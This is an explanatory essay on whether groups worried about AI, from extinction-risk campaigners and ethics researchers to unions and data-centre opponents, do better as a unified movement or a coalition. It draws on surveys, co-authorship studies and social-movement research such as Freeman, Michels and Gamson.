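# One movement or many: how groups concerned with AI risk organise

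## The groups concerned with AI risk and the ways they can organise

Artificial intelligence (AI) has drawn opposition from people who otherwise have little in common. Those campaigning include trade unions, actors, parents, churches, people who live near planned data centres (the buildings that house the computers AI systems run on) and researchers who fear human extinction. These groups can work together in two broad ways. In a unified movement, they accept one leadership and one programme, and the leaders can make commitments that bind everyone. In a coalition, they keep their own leaders, money and aims, and act together only on agreed matters.

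The groups differ enormously in size. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* described a march of about 200 people in San Francisco on 21 March 2026 as the largest AI safety protest in US history. The AFL-CIO, a federation of American unions, represents nearly 15 million workers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026), but probably few of them joined a union because of AI. The campaigners with the strongest views on AI need allies, but the largest organisations have other issues to work on.

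### What the groups ask for

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on extinction risk, wants governments to ban superintelligence. It uses the term to mean swarms of autonomous AI systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, its head, Andrea Miotti, cites a bill that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026 and legislation that US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced.

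AI ethics researchers study harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions about jobs or credit. Their demands also cover physical infrastructure. The AI Now Institute's *The Need for Transformative, North Star Policy*, to which community and environmental groups contributed, calls for policy to stop the rapid spread of data centres.

In February 2026, California's unions backed a narrower measure, Senate Bill 947, which would require human oversight when an employer uses an algorithm to justify disciplining or dismissing someone (Los Angeles Times, *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers*, 2026). On 30 September the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) announced that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed workplace AI bills that the federation sponsored.

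The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026 combines the demands of performers, faith groups and child-safety advocates. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank on risks from technology, helped to coordinate it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA signed the declaration, which calls for mandatory labels on AI-generated content. The Congress of Christian Leaders also signed it, and it rules out legal personhood for AI systems, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. The signatories also want companies to test systems before release for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts, and want criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The declaration has 34 principles, so readers cannot tell from a signature which ones a church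 or union would campaign for.

Opponents of data centres want construction to stop. In a June 2026 letter organised by the environmental group Food & Water Watch, more than 520 organisations asked Congress for a national moratorium on approving and building new "hyperscale" (very large) centres, according to the group's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

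These groups overlap. VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'* (September 2026) reports that Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, now takes warnings of human extinction seriously. PauseAI (2024), which campaigns over extinction risk, also asks for a ban on training AI on copyrighted material, partly because the ban would slow progress towards superintelligence. Unions also disagree with one another. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) focuses on the conflict between construction workers, who build data centres, and the many white-collar workers who oppose the centres.

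### The split between AI safety and AI ethics

Two overlapping research communities supply many of the campaigners' arguments. AI safety grew out of writing by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on the existential risk from machines more capable than people. AI ethics grew when systems already in use began to cause visible harm (Bo, Aoyagui et al., *Studying People to Study AI*, 2026). The two communities had disagreed for years, but their dispute became much more public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Critics replied that the letter focused on speculative risks and ignored harms that the industry was already causing.

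In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe the stereotypes of the AI safety and AI ethics communities. Safety people supposedly care about extinction, think the problem is technical and believe the hype about AI, while ethics people supposedly care about present injustice, think the problem is social and reject the hype. They call this a false binary because many people hold combinations of views that fit neither description, and because security specialists, regulators, open-source developers and others belong to neither camp. Both communities also think that technology companies seldom take ethics seriously, want strong regulation, and often support the same proposals.

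The argument is about how people sort one another, and it does not resolve their real disagreements. Safety researchers generally expect that someone will eventually build agents that nobody can control. Ethics researchers think the chance of this is negligible or zero for the foreseeable future, and this difference explains much of the dispute over money and urgency. Bristow and colleagues believe that only a minority reject attempts to bridge the divide, but they give no count and withheld some references to protect individuals, so readers cannot check how common each view is.

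In December 2025, Roytburg and Miller published *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, for which they collected 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of 12 conferences. They kept the 6,442 papers, by 20,690 authors, that matched hand-made lists of safety or ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. They counted a paper that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, one that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. They scored authors the same way, then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written together.

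In that network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. The figure would be near 50% if the pure safety and pure ethics authors had mixed at random. Safety and ethics authors were also harder to connect through chains of co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

The 83.1% figure needs some care because 51% of the authors in the network are mixed. The percentages for each camp (73.5% for safety authors, 68.2% for ethics authors) fit the overall figure exactly if the calculation has only two categories. This suggests that Roytburg and Miller either left mixed authors out or assigned each of them to a side. If they left them out, the 83.1% describes only the half of the field that never crosses over. Their claim that a few brokers hold the two fields together is weaker still.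 The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps, but the figure is 52.9% when the camp labels are shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the co-authorship network and little from the divide.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what papers discuss instead of who wrote them. They collected 3,555 papers and had a language model score the 3,536 with full text on how far each engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. The model classed 95.4% of them as disengagement and only 32 papers as radical confrontation. Disengagement is therefore far more common than hostility, which is fairly good news for anyone building a coalition. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that communities which merely coexist, each with its own agenda, can still form broad coalitions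 and present a united front to regulators. They also warn that coexistence makes it easy to borrow the other side's concerns as rhetorical cover without changing anything.

Both studies count papers, and campaigners do not necessarily behave as co-authors do. How far campaigners can cooperate depends partly on how they choose to organise.

### Forms of organisation

Several arrangements lie between one organisation and no coordination at all. The table gives the usual pattern for each, though actual bodies vary.

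| Form | Who can commit whom | Who holds the money | How a member leaves | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single organisation | Leaders commit the whole organisation | One treasury | People resign; a branch that leaves usually gives up the name | ControlAI |
| Federation: a lasting body with shared rules and a central office | The centre commits members within the shared rules | Members keep their own funds and pay dues to the centre | By a formal decision to disaffiliate | AFL-CIO |
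| Lasting coalition | A committee speaks for members on the agreed demand only | Each member; some pay for shared staff | It withdraws its name and the coalition goes on | Stop Data Centers Coalition |
| Campaign coalition: formed for one goal, such as a law | Each member commits itself, text by text | Each member; lead groups carry most costs | It stops signing or taking part | Letter to Congress on workers and AI |
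| Event coalition: formed for one march, letter or vote | Nobody, beyond the event | Organisers share the costs | It withdraws before the event; afterwards there is nothing to leave | London march, February 2026 |
| Uncoordinated groups | Nobody | Each group | There is nothing to leave | Residents of Howell Township, Michigan |

A unified movement needs one of the top two forms, and a federation qualifies only if its central body can bind its members on the issue in question. The AFL-CIO, which has 65 member unions, shows how a federation works, but it is not a federation of AI campaigners because it took up AI as one cause among many.

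The Stop Data Centers Coalition dates from June 2026. Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026) names eight organisations on the coalition's coordinating committee and reports that more than 500 have joined its call for a nationwide halt.

The campaign coalition in the table formed around a letter, published in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The institute and three partners led 40 organisations in the appeal, and by 7 May 2026 the Future of Life Institute and Oxfam America had added their names. The Economic Policy Institute also lists Data & Society, which researches the social effects of technology, among the signatories, so the split between safety and ethics did not stop groups on both sides from signing the same letter. The four lead organisations went on to produce a series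 of policy briefs together, including the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, so this was more than an event coalition formed for a single letter.

The London march brought together PauseAI UK; Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies; and Pull the Plug, which campaigns on present harms (PauseAI, 2026). In Howell Township, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting on 23 September 2025 to oppose a billion-dollar data centre, and more than a hundred spoke, Understanding AI reported. Local opposition to data centres disrupted at least 75 projects in the first four months of 2026, according to *Elevating Data Center Activism for the 2028 Election*, a Common Dreams opinion article sympathetic to the campaigns.

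Further down the table, members can leave more easily, and a leader's promises are less reliable to anyone negotiating with the group. A legislator who makes a deal with ControlAI can expect its staff to keep to it, but cannot know whether 500 organisations would accept a compromise made by a committee of eight. A loose structure also protects members, because nobody in a coalition can give up another group's demand.

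### What makes an agenda developer-led

A developer-led agenda is a set of AI problems and remedies chosen mainly by the companies that build AI. The term describes where the agenda came from and doesn't imply that its proposals are worse than a campaign group's.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, three leading developers, called for "pacing" AI development. Miotti objects that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction, but it would at least give governments more time to pass the ban he wants. If a group that had campaigned for a ban dropped it because the companies were offering pacing, its agenda would have become developer-led, however sensible pacing might be. PauseAI published its proposal for a global pause in 2024, so its agenda does not become developer-led if a company later moves towards the idea.

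Nichols (2026) reported in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* that AI companies and unions have formed a joint group, which aims to work with governments on data centre standards. Good standards for how the centres are built might well reduce the burden on neighbours, but they don't address whether anyone should build the centres at all for now, which is the question campaigners for a moratorium raise. It is harder in this case to tell whether the agenda is developer-led, because that depends on how much of it the unions wrote.

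Some critics apply the label to extinction risk as a whole. Bristow and colleagues say that talk of existential risk can serve companies by making their products sound powerful, attracting staff and investment, and drawing attention away from copyright and surveillance. That is a reason to look closely at who promotes the subject, but it does not settle whether the risk is real. The companies would probably not have chosen Miotti's demand for a ban.

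### Three tests

The comparison of unified movements with coalitions rests on three tests.

One way to judge a form of organisation is by whether it can win a demand, meaning that a government or company adopts the demand or a recognisable part of it, and that the campaign plausibly helped. The second condition is often the difficult one. New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on new data centres on 4 June 2026, a week before the Stop Data Centers Coalition announced itself, and Governor Kathy Hochul had imposed a statewide moratorium by July. The coalition itself can claim at most some of the credit for the governor's decision, although some of its members had campaigned for much longer.

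One test of a group is whether it can keep its aims. It passes if it still presses its original demands after dealing with officials, allies, donors and companies, or if it changed them for reasons its members accept. This test applies most directly to developer-led agendas, because a group can win many concessions that a company was already willing to make.

Groups have to survive defeats, victories, quarrels and the loss of a leader or a donor. An event coalition is only meant to last until its march is over, so it is better judged by whether its partners are willing to march together again.

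## Agreeing on a demand

Groups that want to campaign together first have to decide what to ask for. Any member of a coalition can refuse a proposed demand, so the choice of demand largely determines which groups take part.

The groups can make one narrow demand, which some possible allies will reject. They can look for a broad demand that all of them accept, such as safety tests before companies release an AI system. Or they can combine several demands in a package, as the signatories of the Pro-Human AI Declaration did. A single demand can also be broad. The Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s and the 2025 statement on superintelligence each made one demand that was intended to win very wide support.

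### A worked example

Suppose groups A, B, C and D have 400, 300, 200 and 100 supporters. Only A and B accept a narrow demand, X, so it has 700 supporters. All four accept a broad demand, Y, so it has 1,000. If X and Y are combined in a package that groups must accept or reject as a whole, C and D will reject it because they reject X. The package then has 700 supporters, the same as X alone.

Y may lose its apparent advantage over X if A was set up to win X and thinks Y a poor substitute. A might then sign but leave most of the work to others. If A puts in half its usual effort, its 400 supporters count as 200, and Y brings the equivalent of 800 supporters. If A puts in only a quarter, they count as 100, and Y brings 700, which is no more than X would bring.

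Counting supporters also leaves out what each demand would achieve. If Y would do almost nothing about the problem that worries A, A could reasonably prefer 700 people asking for X to 1,000 asking for Y.

The package does badly here because C and D object to X. If they were indifferent to X, they might sign the package to get Y, and it would then bring all 1,000 supporters, with A working at full strength. Anyone drafting a package therefore needs to know whether the allies oppose one another's demands or are only uninterested in them. Construction workers who build data centres, for example, have an obvious reason to oppose a moratorium on building them but no obvious reason to oppose labels on AI-generated content.

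A coalition can also run both campaigns. A and B press for X in their own names, and all four groups press for Y together. If A and B divide their effort equally, X gets the equivalent of 350 supporters and Y gets 650. Both campaigns are smaller than they could have been, but C and D don't have to endorse X. This would be harder for a unified movement, because its leaders' demands commit everybody.

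### Agreeing on what to do, but not on why

Judges routinely agree on how to decide a case without agreeing on the underlying theory, which the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an "incompletely theorised agreement". Judges with different theories of free speech, for example, can agree on the outcome of a particular case and leave open which theory is right.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed that AI researchers do the same. Those worried about near-term harms and those worried about long-term ones could choose policies that both want, and carry on disagreeing about the rest. Stix and Maas recommend this under two conditions: the disagreement looks unlikely to end soon or there is too little time to argue it out, and the groups share a practical problem that cannot wait. The dispute over extinction risk fits the first condition well. The second depends on how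 urgent one thinks AI policy is, and Stix and Maas admit they assume it is urgent.

They sketch four areas where such agreements might work:

- **Publishing research that others could misuse.** Some people fear criminals and the abuse of vulnerable groups, while others fear the eventual open release of much more advanced systems. Both have grounds to want more caution.
- **Military AI.** Activists, lawyers and institutions from both camps had already worked together on this for years.
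- **Disinformation.** A society that cannot tell what is true will handle both present and future risks badly.
- **Systems that covertly steer people's behaviour.** Critics of surveillance want these restricted now. People with a longer view fear that one generation could use them to fix its values permanently.

Stix and Maas base their case for a united front partly on history. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel between the nanotechnologists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced their field to a caricature, which Stix and Maas regard as a missed chance to get politicians interested in developing it responsibly. Natural and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems were more successful. From the 1950s, they held to a few concrete policy goals and built links with officials and Soviet scientists, which prepared the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. The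 third example is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on standards for work with recombinant DNA.

Three selected cases cannot show that unity usually helps. The cases also involve experts, who mostly needed to convince officials, whereas a union or a residents' group has members who joined for a particular reason and may leave if it gets little attention. Asilomar is also an awkward precedent for AI campaigners because the scientists there were setting rules for their own research, and campaigners who distrust AI developers may not want them to do the same.

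Stix and Maas acknowledge two drawbacks to agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. The agreement can fail without warning when the technology changes, because nobody has worked out which future cases it covers. Groups that settle on a policy too early may also stop the conversation that would have led both to a better one.

They worry most about vagueness. A careless agreement might say that developers should ensure responsible AI development, when the groups needed a certification scheme with named tests. Allies would then have given up arguing about principles without getting a policy in return. A vague demand also makes a developer-led agenda more likely, because a company can endorse responsible development without changing anything and then decide for itself what the phrase requires. It would have much less freedom with a list of tests that somebody else had written.

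### Agreeing on a word

Allies sometimes only think they agree. In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*, Critch (2023) introduced the term "conflationary alliance" for an alliance that depends on people using one word for different things. Between 2008 and 2018, he had about thirty long conversations, mostly with academics, about what they meant by "consciousness". He lists 17 answers, including introspection, the feeling of being awake and the sense of where one's body is. People seemed surprised more than 80% of the time when he told them what others had said. But almost all of them valued whatever they meant by the word, so they could agree that conscious beings deserve protection.

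According to Critch, such an alliance grows because of the confusion, since each extra meaning brings in people who would not have joined a campaign for any of the others. The members then have a motive to avoid definitions, because a clear one would split them into smaller groups. He thinks they can also avoid definitions out of habit, without anyone intending to hold the alliance together.

The conversations are weak evidence because Critch took few notes and reconstructed the answers from memory. But the general idea doesn't depend much on what thirty people said about consciousness, and campaigners can check it against their own slogans. Critch also lists "safety" as a term that people in AI may be using in this way, although he doesn't argue the point.

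The word "safety" could unite groups that want different things. A parents' group may want chatbots that never encourage a child to self-harm, a union may want a person to check every automated dismissal, and ControlAI wants nobody to build superintelligence. All three could march behind a banner that says "Safe AI now". But if the alliance didn't define "safe", a company could choose the meaning itself. It might add parental controls and announce that it had listened. The parents might well be satisfied, but the other groups would have helped to win a concession that does nothing for them.

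An incompletely theorised agreement avoids this problem if its members know that they disagree and have named the action they want. One way to check is to ask each group separately which law or company decision would satisfy it. If the answers differ, the groups still need to agree on a demand, even though they share a slogan.

People who work on AI safety disagree about how much this matters. Some want to use every other worry about AI to build support for policies they already favour. Others expect such broad alliances to backfire. Both sides rely mainly on personal experience, but they disagree partly because they have different views about which policies would help. If a modest law would make AI much safer and lacked only votes, it would hardly matter why people voted for it. But some safety advocates think only drastic measures would be enough, such as strict limits on how many AI chips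 a private person may own, or a pause in AI development that the US negotiates with China. They doubt that politicians would accept such measures without first understanding that companies are trying to build systems more capable than any human, and that nobody knows how to control those systems reliably. They therefore see time spent on unrelated present-day harms as mostly a distraction.

This worry is reasonable for drastic demands but much weaker for modest ones. Someone who joins because of a rising electricity bill can support a halt to data centres without any view on superintelligence. But the same person may see no point in an international pause on AI training, so an organiser who counted on their support for it would have overestimated the alliance's strength.

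### Packaging other causes with superintelligence

*Keep the Coalition Large* argues against packages of demands. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, and it answers people who would like a simpler campaign against AI in general, including AI art and robotic weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares want a coalition that seeks only a ban on superintelligence and welcomes people with any opinion on AI art, drone warfare, self-driving cars or AI in schools.

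They think that coalition could be lost if members refuse to work with anyone who disagrees with them about another issue, such as AI art, or if organisers require everyone who helps with superintelligence to agree to a whole list of other issues. They encourage people to campaign on those other issues separately.

If Anyone Builds It takes the Cold War as its model. The US and the Soviet Union each regarded the other as a terrible threat, but they treated nuclear war as a different kind of danger and cooperated to prevent it, with a direct line between Washington and Moscow and treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. The book proposes that people likewise act together to prevent extinction, even if they remain opponents on everything else.

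The argument is right that each added condition can only reduce the number of groups able to accept all of them. But a group that is able to join may not want to. The two governments already believed that nuclear war could destroy them, so neither needed persuading to care about it. A teachers' union or a group of illustrators may agree that extinction would be bad and still spend its money elsewhere, because its members pay it to protect their jobs. A campaign that doesn't address such groups' own reasons for joining may get their signatures and little else. In the worked example, these groups would accept a demand and then do a quarter of the work.

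Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence for this reply in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

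Of the six themes, jobs came first, children also did very well, and extinction came last. The abstract says extinction was the lowest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second-last for most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This kind of test ranks messages against one another, so one theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. Nobody in the survey had to sign or write anything. Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner might say about extinction, and a single badly received message was enough to pull down the average for mental health. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to make AI risk a public priority, so they want to find messages that work, and they didn't assume that worry leads to action. People in their focus groups cared a lot about jobs but often thought it was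 up to them to retrain, and seldom connected jobs with politics, so a coalition built on jobs would have to make that connection for them.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that separate concerns can lead to broad policy without groups agreeing on a shared set of demands. Air quality, biodiversity and energy security were once separate subjects and gradually came together as "the environment". Similarly, politicians who hear from parents, workers and others might pass rules that cover more than any one group's complaint. A law prompted by chatbot-related suicides could require tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also help against catastrophic risks.

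They acknowledge that the environment is only an analogy. Legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public and change nothing else. Even the more ambitious version might not satisfy extinction campaigners, because audits and liability rules allow companies to keep building more powerful systems. Supporters of a ban could then face the choice that A faced over Y.

### What the climate movement had in common

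Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* compares AI campaigners with the climate movement, whose groups also have many motives. Some climate groups try to change how the public thinks, while others run local campaigns, press energy companies as shareholders or help elect green candidates. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks this mixture works because everyone agrees on one overall goal, to slow and reverse global heating. Climate campaigners also connected this distant danger with nearby ones such as traffic pollution.

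The groups concerned with AI have no such goal yet. Film writers striking over AI clauses, neighbours of a data centre and researchers who write about superintelligence have no shared measure to aim at, whereas climate campaigners have temperature. Rogers suggests they might find a common aim if they met regularly. That seems worth trying, although meetings would not remove conflicts of interest between, for instance, people who build data centres and people who live beside them.

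PauseAI US takes a different approach. Felix de Simone, its organising director, told Transformer that the group welcomes people with any concern about AI, as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. This is an incompletely theorised agreement inside a single organisation, so a unified movement can also have members with different motives, though it cannot easily accommodate members who want different solutions.

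Other people Transformer consulted were more doubtful. Anton Leicht, a researcher, argues that AI safety is a poor subject for a broad movement. He expects such a movement to reduce the subject to slogans and support unworkable proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI safety, fears that people who badly misunderstand the situation would overwhelm an alliance with wider anti-AI groups. He cites the dispute over data centres' water use as an example of disagreement between the two sides.

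Allies can ask for the same moratorium on data centres without agreeing about water use, but an offer of compromise could divide them. If a company promised to recycle its cooling water, residents might consider the problem largely solved, while people who oppose the centre because of the AI systems inside it would have gained nothing. The coalition would have to decide whether to accept, and its members' different reasons, which they had sensibly left out of the original demand, would then matter. It helps to agree in advance on which offers the coalition will refuse.

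De Simone also wants to keep the cause acceptable to both American parties, so that it doesn't become partisan as climate change did. A long package makes that harder, since each added item could put off one side.

Campaigners can also make a smaller demand first and a larger one later. Transformer recounts that British abolitionists formed a committee against the slave trade in 1787 and won a ban on the trade in 1807, and that full abolition of slavery took about three decades more. The limited demand did not prevent the larger one. But the whole process took about fifty years, and people who expect superintelligence within a few years don't believe they have that long, which is one reason they resist starting with a smaller demand.

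### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some AI ethics researchers fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. If they are right, an ethics group could hurt its own cause by joining a coalition with extinction campaigners, even if it supported the coalition's demand.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe make the public less concerned about AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in the US and the UK, with more than 10,000 participants according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities. They showed participants different accounts of AI's risks, including dramatic warnings, and compared their levels of concern afterwards. The warnings increased concern about catastrophe and did not reduce concern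 about present harms.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes Hoes's summary, according to which a sample of 10,800 people consistently ranked bias, misinformation and job loss above existential threats. The essay argues more broadly that one worry about AI usually adds to another. It also points out that Hoes dismissed existential risk as "sci-fi doom", so any bias she had would probably have worked against her result.

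The experiments are good evidence against the idea that frightened readers stop caring about discrimination. They did not measure effects on parliamentary timetables, newspaper front pages or foundation budgets, where limited time, space or money means one subject can displace another. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. An ethics group considering a coalition can therefore worry less about losing the public's concern and more about who chooses the speakers and spends the money.

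Search data also suggest that extinction is not crowding out other subjects, since so few people look it up. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the well-known open letters and the first AI safety summit, and that searches for "AI regulation" rose from near zero only when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. They acknowledge that search trends are a rough guide.

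Some advocates of a campaign on present harms go further, claiming that the Seismic Foundation found concern about losing control of AI falling from 67% to 36% in two years. The press release for the foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a survey of more than 10,000 people, mentions no such fall. The only 67% in it is the share of parents who would worry if their child developed a romantic relationship with an AI. Seismic did its fieldwork in June 2025, so the survey could not show a two-year trend without an earlier one to compare it with. In November 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues, citing that survey among others, wrote that concern about loss of control was holding steady at around 60%. The claimed fall is therefore not good evidence that extinction messages have failed.

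Even the 60% depends on how pollsters ask. In Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, a US survey from summer 2025, 85% of people were concerned, including 27% who were only "somewhat" concerned. Without them, the total is 58%. A poll that GZERO Media (2026) reported in June also found loss of human control among the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse. None of these polls can show whether concern is rising or falling, because that would require asking comparable people the same question at least twice.

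## What a single organisation gains, and why it splits

Once campaigners agree on a demand, somebody has to decide when to press it, who will speak for it and what to accept in return. The leaders of a single organisation can decide these things themselves. That makes the organisation quicker and more reliable to deal with, but it gives members who disagree with the leaders a reason to leave.

### What central leadership provides

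Suppose a minister tells campaigners on Monday that the government will add compulsory safety tests for AI systems to a bill on Thursday if they stop attacking the rest of the bill.

The head of a single organisation can respond to a proposal after consulting a few colleagues. A coalition of eight organisations that decides by consensus needs eight replies, and some may have to wait for a board meeting. If each organisation has a 90% chance of accepting and they decide independently, the chance that all eight accept is about 43%. Allies usually talk to one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but unanimous consent still gets harder as a coalition grows.

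The organisation then has to explain the deal. If all its spokespeople give the same account, journalists will report that campaigners support the tests. In a coalition, one member might praise the tests while another calls them a betrayal, and the minister would wonder what the government had gained.

Leaders also need some control over tactics. If a local branch blockades a minister's office, the leaders of a single organisation can tell it to stop and expel it if it refuses. A coalition can remove a group from its list of members, but it usually has no control over the group's staff, money or name.

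The minister wants the attacks to stop, and a leader can promise that only if the members will go along. Members can resign, and if the tests turn out to be feeble, the angriest may set up a rival group and resume the attacks. Even a strong leader can therefore commit members only to deals that most of them would tolerate.

Central leadership can come from a team rather than one person. *What Works?* (Fuller, 2005), a review of research on nonviolent movements, reports that teams of leaders with varied backgrounds tend to make better strategic decisions than a single leader, partly because they have more information. In 1963 Martin Luther King and his colleagues were debating whether children should join dangerous protests in Birmingham, Alabama. Other leaders began to include children while King was away, and he accepted the decision when he returned. Fuller thinks the campaign might well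 have failed if King alone had planned it.

### Leaders whom nobody chose

Some activists distrust leaders so much that they try to do without them, as many American women's liberation groups did around 1970. Jo Freeman (1972) argued in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* that these groups had leaders anyway, and that the other members had no way to control them.

Freeman argues that any group that meets for long enough develops a structure. Some members are friends who talk between meetings, listen to one another more attentively and often settle a question before the others have discussed it. If the group has no formal rules, only these friends know how it makes decisions. The group never gave them power, so it has no procedure for taking it away. Freeman doesn't accuse them of conspiring and thinks many try to act responsibly, but the other members can't make them do so.

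Deciding things informally among friends also excludes people. A woman with a full-time job had little time to make the right friends, so a formal vote would have given her more influence.

Journalists make the problem worse because they want someone to quote. If a movement doesn't choose spokespeople, journalists do, usually picking women who are already well known. Other members resent these "stars" but cannot replace them. Some stars leave after their colleagues attack them, and others stay in public life but stop feeling answerable to the movement.

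Freeman thought unstructured groups were good for discussion but bad at getting things done. The exceptions were small groups of similar people who had one narrow task, talked constantly and could do one another's jobs. A committee organising a single march might meet those conditions, but a national movement could not. Only formal bodies such as the National Organization for Women could run a national campaign. Unstructured groups could join it or stay out, but they could not set its priorities.

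Freeman wanted members to choose people for specific tasks and hold them to account. She also wanted groups to spread authority widely, rotate jobs, share information and give everyone access to resources such as a printing press. Cathy Levine's reply, *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (Black Rose, 1974), defended small leaderless groups and argued that Freeman had maligned them. Freeman relied on what she had seen in one movement and did not compare the results of structured and unstructured groups, so her essay is better evidence that hidden leaders exist than that formal leaders win more.

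The essay isn't an argument for one big organisation either, because a coalition can elect a committee and publish its decisions. If it doesn't, the group that drafts the joint letters, keeps the mailing list or pays for the hall may end up running it. An AI coalition with no official leader could easily drift towards the priorities of its best-staffed member.

### What central leadership costs

A company that wants to soften a unified movement's demands has to win over only one set of leaders. Suppose it has a 20% chance of winning over the leaders of any given organisation, and therefore of the whole unified movement. If the movement consists of ten independent organisations instead, the company has about a one in ten million chance of winning over all ten, but an 89% chance of winning over at least one.

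Real organisations share donors, friends and advisers, so their decisions are not fully independent. Still, a coalition is more likely to lose a member to a separate deal, while a unified movement is more likely to lose everything at once. The same applies when a political party or an internal faction wants to take over, or when a donor has its own priorities.

Central leadership is also hard on members who disagree. A coalition member who dislikes a joint statement can decline to sign it and stay in the coalition. In a single organisation, dissenters have to put up with the leaders' decision, try to overturn it or leave. A leader who makes large commitments on members' behalf will probably produce more dissenters, and the organisation splits if enough of them leave together.

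Leaders may also start to value the organisation more than its aims. Robert Michels described this in *Political Parties* (1911), drawing largely on Germany's Social Democrats. As a party grew, it needed full-time officials, who came to depend on it for their income and standing. They then avoided risks that might destroy the party, even when its original aims required taking them. Small groups in a coalition have salaries to pay too, but if one becomes timid, the others can carry on.

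### Gamson's 53 groups

The sociologist William Gamson made the best-known attempt to test whether organisation matters. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he randomly sampled 53 groups that had challenged powerful interests in the US between 1800 and 1945. He recorded whether opponents accepted each group as a legitimate representative, and whether the people it represented gained new advantages. By the second measure, 26 groups (49%) succeeded.

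A group can succeed on one measure and fail on the other. Gamson called it co-optation when a group won acceptance but no new advantages. A modern example would be an AI campaign group that gets a seat on a company's advisory board but no change in the company's plans. Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, notes that Gamson mostly analysed acceptance and new advantages separately and made little use of combined outcomes such as co-optation.

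Gamson found that centralised groups succeeded more often than decentralised ones, and bureaucratic groups more often than informal ones. Groups also did better if they avoided factional splits, focused on a single issue, or gave members benefits outsiders couldn't get. These findings appear to favour a disciplined organisation with one demand.

But Gamson mostly compared one characteristic at a time. If centralised groups also tended to have modest goals, for example, he could not tell from his tables which of the two had helped. The sample was small and included many trade unions, and one group's success may have depended on another's. Because Gamson published his data, other researchers could test his conclusions by analysing several characteristics together.

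*The success of protest groups* (Steedly and Foley, 1979) found that groups with many strong alliances tended to do better than groups fighting alone. Groups that threatened to replace or destroy established ones usually failed. Giugni lists the five characteristics the study linked to success, which do not include centralisation. In order of importance, they are not trying to displace an opponent, having many allies, avoiding factional splits, having specific and limited goals, and being willing to use sanctions.

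In *Characteristics of Successful American Protest Groups*, Frey, Dietz and Kalof (1992) analysed Gamson's original sample, a version with corrections that another critic, Jack Goldstone, had proposed, and a version with their own changes. Groups that won new advantages stood out for not having tried to displace their opponents and not having split into factions.

The finding about splits has therefore held up better than the one about centralisation. Fuller attributes it to factions competing for resources and fighting each other instead of their opponents. Centralisation might still help indirectly by preventing splits. But defeat may also cause splits, since members of a losing group have more to quarrel about.

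Goldstone's reanalysis found that organisation and tactics had no effect on success, and that national crises mattered more. Gamson disputed this, and the argument continued in the journals. If Goldstone was right, a campaigner's choice of structure matters less than whether the group still exists when a crisis arrives.

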